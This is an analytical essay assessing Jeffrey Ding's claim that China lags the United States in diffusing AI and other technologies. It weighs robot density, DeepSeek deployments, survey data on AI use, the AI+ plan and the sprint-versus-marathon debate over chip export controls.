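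China's robot density depends heavily on how many manufacturing workers are counted. China had about 1.75 million industrial robots in operation in 2023, so a density of 470 robots per 10,000 workers implies a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million. China's 2018 economic census counted more than 100 million people in manufacturing. Using the census figure gives a density of about 170, well below the American one. China is therefore either far ahead of the United States or far behind it, depending on whether the count includes the millions of people who work in small workshops.

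The larger workforce figure suits Ding's purposes better because he wants to know how thoroughly a technology has spread through an economy, and small workshops are where it may not have arrived. On that basis, the robot data still support him on the intensive margin. But China now installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year, and the national total also matters for assessing power. A country can be less automated per worker than its rival and still have a much larger automated industry.

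The cloud comparison is harder to update. Ding's figure was a share of firms' IT budgets in 2017, while market researchers usually publish a country's total spending on cloud services. Totals depend on the size of the economy and, in recent years, on demand for computing to train and run AI models. A large American lead in total spending would fit Ding's claim, but it would not show that ordinary Chinese firms still use the cloud at less than half the American rate.

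Some of the strongest evidence of Chinese adoption concerns technologies that Ding's article barely discusses. WIPO reports that the world's stock of electric cars grew by 45 percent in 2024, with China and emerging economies increasingly driving adoption, and that China accounted for most of the growth in high-speed rail. Ding had already treated high-speed rail as an exception. Electric cars are a second large exception and are harder to discount, because their spread required millions of separate purchases as well as new factories, suppliers and charging stations.

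These data make it difficult to describe China as having a single national capacity for diffusion that is low for every technology. They don't overturn Ding's claim about business software, which is a different kind of technology with different buyers. The record since 2020 better fits the narrower claim that China spreads some technologies extremely fast, particularly where the state builds the network or subsidises the buyer, but may still be slow where thousands of ordinary firms have to reorganise their work around a new tool.

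## The dispute over AI adoption in China, 2023 to 2026

Ding testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. There was still little use of generative AI to measure in either the United States or China, so he assessed how well each country could train people to put AI to work.

Ding set a low bar for a university's AI teaching, requiring only that it employ at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021, 29 Chinese universities and 159 American ones met it. The data came from CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their research papers. Ding repeated the comparison in his September 2023 testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, and in his 2024 essay for the Foreign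 Policy Research Institute. He reasons that a general-purpose technology requires average engineers in a great many firms, and that counts of computer science graduates ignore the quality of their education.

The indicator counts a department with one such researcher the same as a department with a hundred, and it ignores the number of students. It also relies on research papers, which Ding elsewhere treats as a sign of innovation capacity. Someone who never publishes at a leading conference may still train good engineers. A gap of more than five to one probably does reflect how few Chinese universities had AI researchers, but it is weak evidence of how many Chinese engineers could install an AI system in a factory. The necessary skills have also changed since 2021. Firms can now rent or download a finished model, so they need fewer people who can train one and more who can fit one into their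 software and routines.

Ding advised Congress to "keep calm" about China's AI capabilities. He told the senators that American regulation of AI would not let China race ahead, and recommended spending on community colleges and on centres that help small businesses adopt new methods. In the 2024 essay he concluded that Washington should worry much less about China overtaking it and more about the risks of a "peaking power" in a long economic slowdown.

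Ding's calm rested partly on a judgement about innovation that soon became outdated. In his Senate testimony, he quoted an article he had written with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, which put China "years, not months" behind in large language models, the kind of AI that powers ChatGPT. By 2024, he was reporting in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that some Chinese models beat their strongest Western competitors on certain benchmarks. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reported that several Chinese models were among the most used in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Because the gap in models has narrowed so much, Ding's case for an American lead depends more on adoption.

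The 2024 essay gives several reasons to expect slow adoption in China. In 2018 cloud adoption among American firms averaged over 85 percent, more than double the Chinese rate, and Ding expects cloud services to be an important way for AI to reach firms. Censorship and rules requiring data to be stored in China have cut small Chinese firms off from foreign cloud services, while large state-owned firms hesitate to store their data with anyone else. China's labour ministry reported a shortage of 5 million people with AI skills.

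Ding grants that the problem is not unique to China. He cites a survey from April 2024 in which only 7 percent of Americans used ChatGPT every day. The essay makes a good case that Chinese firms were struggling to adopt AI, but its comparisons with the United States mostly concern older technologies.

### DeepSeek's all-in-one machines

Events in early 2025 seemed to contradict Ding's thesis. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, quickly became famous, and the Financial Times reported a nationwide push to install the models in places from hospitals to local governments. A Chinese think tank counted 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March.

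Ding replied in *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of ChinAI, his newsletter of translations from Chinese. He asked how these institutions were running the models. Many had bought an "all-in-one machine", a server with DeepSeek already installed. He translated an investigation by the technology outlet Leiphone, which found that demand had collapsed within months. One salesperson said inquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to a little over ten. Leiphone asked many vendors about repeat orders and found only one that had received any, from a research institute that ordered two machines.

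The machines failed for several reasons. Vendors often announced that a machine worked with a customer's software before they had made the two compatible, which could take months. In large hospitals the machine might not support enough simultaneous users, and in small ones the existing computer systems were too old. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* reports that some units ran only a "distilled" model, a smaller and weaker copy of the original, and that buyers could not easily update the software without new hardware. Some companies gave up when they realised they lacked the skills to maintain the system. Ding thinks many of the early buyers, mainly state-owned firms and local governments, just wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek.

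As the steel industry showed, a count of first users, such as the 72 governments, doesn't measure how heavily anyone used the machines. But Leiphone's evidence comes largely from people who sell one kind of product. A hospital that stopped asking about servers may have started using a model through the cloud or an app on its doctors' phones. The reporting discredits the early headlines but doesn't provide a rate of adoption.

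### The AI+ plan and the case for China

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan called "AI+" to spread AI through the economy. Lawfare's *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (2026) reports that the plan targets 70 percent adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In December 2025 eight ministries added a plan for manufacturing, with targets for particular production processes in industries such as shipbuilding, steel and textiles. These targets are government goals rather than measures of actual adoption, and they give local officials a reason to count any installation as adoption, much as the DeepSeek buyers did.

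Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire, political economists at Harvard, make the fullest case that China is well equipped to spread AI. In their April 2026 working paper, *China's Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy*, they agree with Ding that adoption matters more than having the best model, but disagree with him about which country's institutions are better at spreading AI.

Their argument starts with Beijing setting a target, which provinces and cities turn into local mandates. Funding comes through what they call the "investor-state". More than 2,000 government funds buy shares in firms in strategic sectors, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global*, a summary of the paper. Large manufacturers then become the first customers, and nearby suppliers make parts quickly and cheaply. In Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen argues that leadership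 in AI models does not produce this system on its own, which implies that a country could have the best models and still use them little in factories.

Their main example is UBTECH, a maker of humanoid robots in Shenzhen. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the company to help bring its robots into local car supply chains. UBTECH's Liuzhou plant reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. Chen says that several Chinese robot makers have passed 1,000 units and that firms in the sector have contracts with manufacturers such as the carmaker BYD and the battery maker CATL.

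That is fast production but not yet much diffusion. A thousand robots is few in a country with well over a million industrial robots, and production figures don't show how much useful work the robots do after delivery. Liuzhou's investment also makes local sales harder to interpret, since a carmaker may take robots to please the city. The paper's other figures for UBTECH, 4,091 patent filings and research spending equal to 62.4 percent of revenue, are the kind of innovation indicators that Ding warns against relying on. The UBTECH case is better evidence that China can build a new industry quickly than that its existing factories have adopted AI.

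Chen acknowledges that humanoid robots still lack the dexterity of a human hand, and that a model trained on text cannot judge distances or anticipate moving objects well enough for a busy production line. He discusses what would follow if engineers solved these problems in the next five to ten years, which is a slow timetable. He also acknowledges that AI deployment is concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai and that local governments are under financial strain. Chen adds that a national campaign can produce reckless investment, and he sees a price war like those in solar panels and electric cars already starting in robotics.

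The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) goes further than Chen and Rithmire. It suggests that China "may already be years ahead" in deploying AI, citing factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, though Leiphone's reporting gives reason for caution about the hospitals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a more modest claim, summarised in Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China is running multiple AI races*, that Chinese firms are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, while American firms spend heavily in pursuit of more general intelligence. This describes where Chinese firms are putting their effort, and they could still be behind on adoption.

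Politics may also slow AI adoption in China. Lawfare describes a 2025 case in which a Beijing company lost in court after replacing an employee with an automated system. The court held that replacing a worker with AI was not valid grounds for dismissal, and that the firm first had to try retraining, reassignment or a new contract. A firm that can't cut jobs has less to gain from automation. The government wants both rapid adoption and stable employment, but so far it has told local officials much more about adoption. Chen says the officials he spoke to had little to say about displaced workers. He links this partly to household registration, which leaves city governments with no formal responsibility for many of the migrants who work in their factories.

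### Who uses AI, and for what

Surveys of individuals now show widespread use in both countries, but the numbers depend greatly on who is counting. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body, reported 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025. By the end of June 2026 there were more than 700 million, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). For the United States, China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026) cites a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Microsoft also publishes estimates for both countries. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United States only 21st in the world, and The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports Microsoft's figure for China.

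| Who measured | Country | Period | Share using AI | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNIC | China | December 2025 | 42.8% | Whole population |
| CNNIC | China | June 2026 | Over 50% | Whole population |
| St. Louis Fed | United States | November 2025 | 54.6% | Working-age adults |
| Microsoft | China | First quarter of 2026 | 16.4% | Working-age population |
| Microsoft | United States | First quarter of 2026 | 31.3% | Working-age population |

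The apparent US lead of about 12 points in surveys of AI use at the end of 2025 could come entirely from the choice of population. CNNIC divides by everyone in China, including infants and the very old, while the American survey covers only adults of working age. China has roughly 960 million people between 15 and 64. If, for illustration, 85 percent of the country's 602 million users were in that range, the Chinese rate would be about 53 percent, almost the same as the American one. CNNIC also counts anyone who used a generative AI product in the previous six months, even if they asked a chatbot only one question.

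Microsoft's estimates make the American lead look much larger, at nearly two to one. They come mainly from computers running Windows and from Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot, and The Star notes that consolidated data for China were lacking. Microsoft's figure for China also barely moved, from 16.3 percent for 2025 (The Wire China, 2026) to 16.4 percent in early 2026, when CNNIC was recording rapid growth. Microsoft is probably missing much of the AI use in China on phones and in domestic apps. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports a later Microsoft figure of 33.0 percent for the United States in the second quarter, which is more useful as a sign of slow American growth than for comparison with China.

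These percentages are all weak evidence about production. In CNNIC's data, 76 percent of users ask generative AI questions, while China Innovation Watch puts the share who generate code at 10.8 percent. The 76 percent figure was already circulating in April, so its appearance in the September report probably doesn't reflect new behaviour. China Innovation Watch sees the same pattern in an OpenAI study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, 40 percent of which were about getting work done. But CNNIC counted people and OpenAI counted conversations, so comparing their figures can't establish which country uses AI more heavily at work.

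The figures for firms are less consistent. The research company IDC reported that 47.5 percent of Chinese industrial firms used AI or AI agents in 2025, up from 9.6 percent the year before. The government's planning agency cited the 47.5 percent figure in August 2025, so it can't cover the full year. According to Yicai Global, CNNIC's September 2026 report put adoption among manufacturers "above a designated size" at more than 30 percent as of June 2026. Part of the difference may come from how each source defines a firm or AI use, but figures this inconsistent are a poor basis for claiming that adoption in Chinese industry has taken off.

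The size limit matters for the same reason that small workshops mattered in the count of robots, because it leaves out the firms where Ding would expect adoption to be slowest. Even among firms in the data that China Innovation Watch reports, AI is less common in production (24 percent) than in research and design (33 percent) or management (32 percent). China's showcase "lighthouse" factories use AI in more than 70 percent of their business activities, but the government selected them as models for others.

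The usual benchmark for firms elsewhere is a 2025 McKinsey survey, in which 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one function and only 23 percent were scaling up AI agents. Its 1,993 respondents came from 105 countries, so it does not give an American rate, and "at least one function" is easier to meet than use on a production line. A fair comparison would require surveying manufacturers of the same size in China and the United States about how much of their production relies on AI. Without such a survey, the figures for firms do not show whether China is behind, as Ding claims, or ahead.

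### A sprint or a marathon

Ding assumes that AI will spread much as electricity and computers did. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that American security officials are training for a sprint, which the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work) would win within a few years. He expects a "diffusion marathon" instead. He told the South China Morning Post, in an interview reproduced in *China vs. USA* (2026), that it would last for decades.

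Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, argued the opposite in a May 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028. It warned that a government with a new military AI capability could field it in "weeks, not years". Ding attacked the paper that month in ChinAI, under the title *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He wrote that he had been hearing since 2017 that general AI was two years away, and noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier expected it in 2026 or 2027.

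This argument is weak. The period Amodei had predicted was not over when Ding wrote, and setting a scenario in 2028 does not amount to predicting a new arrival date. People can also be wrong about the date and still be right that the technology is improving very fast, as it has since 2017.

Ding's better argument is that organisations take time to change, however good the technology is. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents could work. Ding asks how long it would take a whole economy or an army to make similar changes. The DeepSeek machines are evidence for this argument, since a more intelligent model would not have replaced a small hospital's old computers or made its managers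 want more from the technology than a press release.

But the OpenAI experiment also supports the other side, because the three engineers did get their product built. The best reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity is that it can do some of the work of adoption itself. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, test the result and explain it to the staff, whereas people had to redesign factories around electric motors. If AI also speeds up AI research, it may improve faster than any earlier technology did. Ding acknowledges this possibility in a sentence, and a reader of the newsletter complained that he was otherwise dismissive of it.

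Some uses of AI may not need wide adoption. A government can look for flaws in a rival's software with a capable model and a small team, even if few of the country's businesses use AI. This is the strongest form of the sprint view, and it falls largely outside Ding's thesis, which concerns economic growth. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the belief in Washington that whoever wins the AI race will gain a lasting and perhaps permanent advantage. Chinese officials seem less persuaded of this than Washington. War on the Rocks finds little public evidence that they regard an American breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat.

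Early data on generative AI partly support both sides. China went from about 249 million users at the end of 2024 to more than 700 million eighteen months later, and Americans took up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. This is far faster than the comparison to a marathon suggests. But in Comin and Mestieri's data, countries also began using each new technology sooner over two centuries, while differences in how intensively they used it grew. Ding's prediction is mainly about intensity of use, so the number of people who have tried a chatbot doesn't contradict it.

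Chen takes a position between the two. He calls frontier models arguably the most important factor influencing adoption, and expects a model that understood the physical world to greatly advance humanoid robots. But he points out that Tesla, with perhaps the best self-driving system in the world, still needed years of work in its factories to mass-produce competitive cars.

The disagreement over timing matters now because it affects the case for American controls on chip exports to China. Chen says the controls have slowed China's leading AI labs but also pushed the country to make its own chips. Domestic suppliers had less than 10 percent of China's AI chip market before the 2022 controls and nearly 50 percent three years later. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, as Ding expects, China has time to finish building that industry, and the controls may do the United States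 more harm than good. If the decisive systems are only two or three years away, delaying China by even a year could justify the controls.
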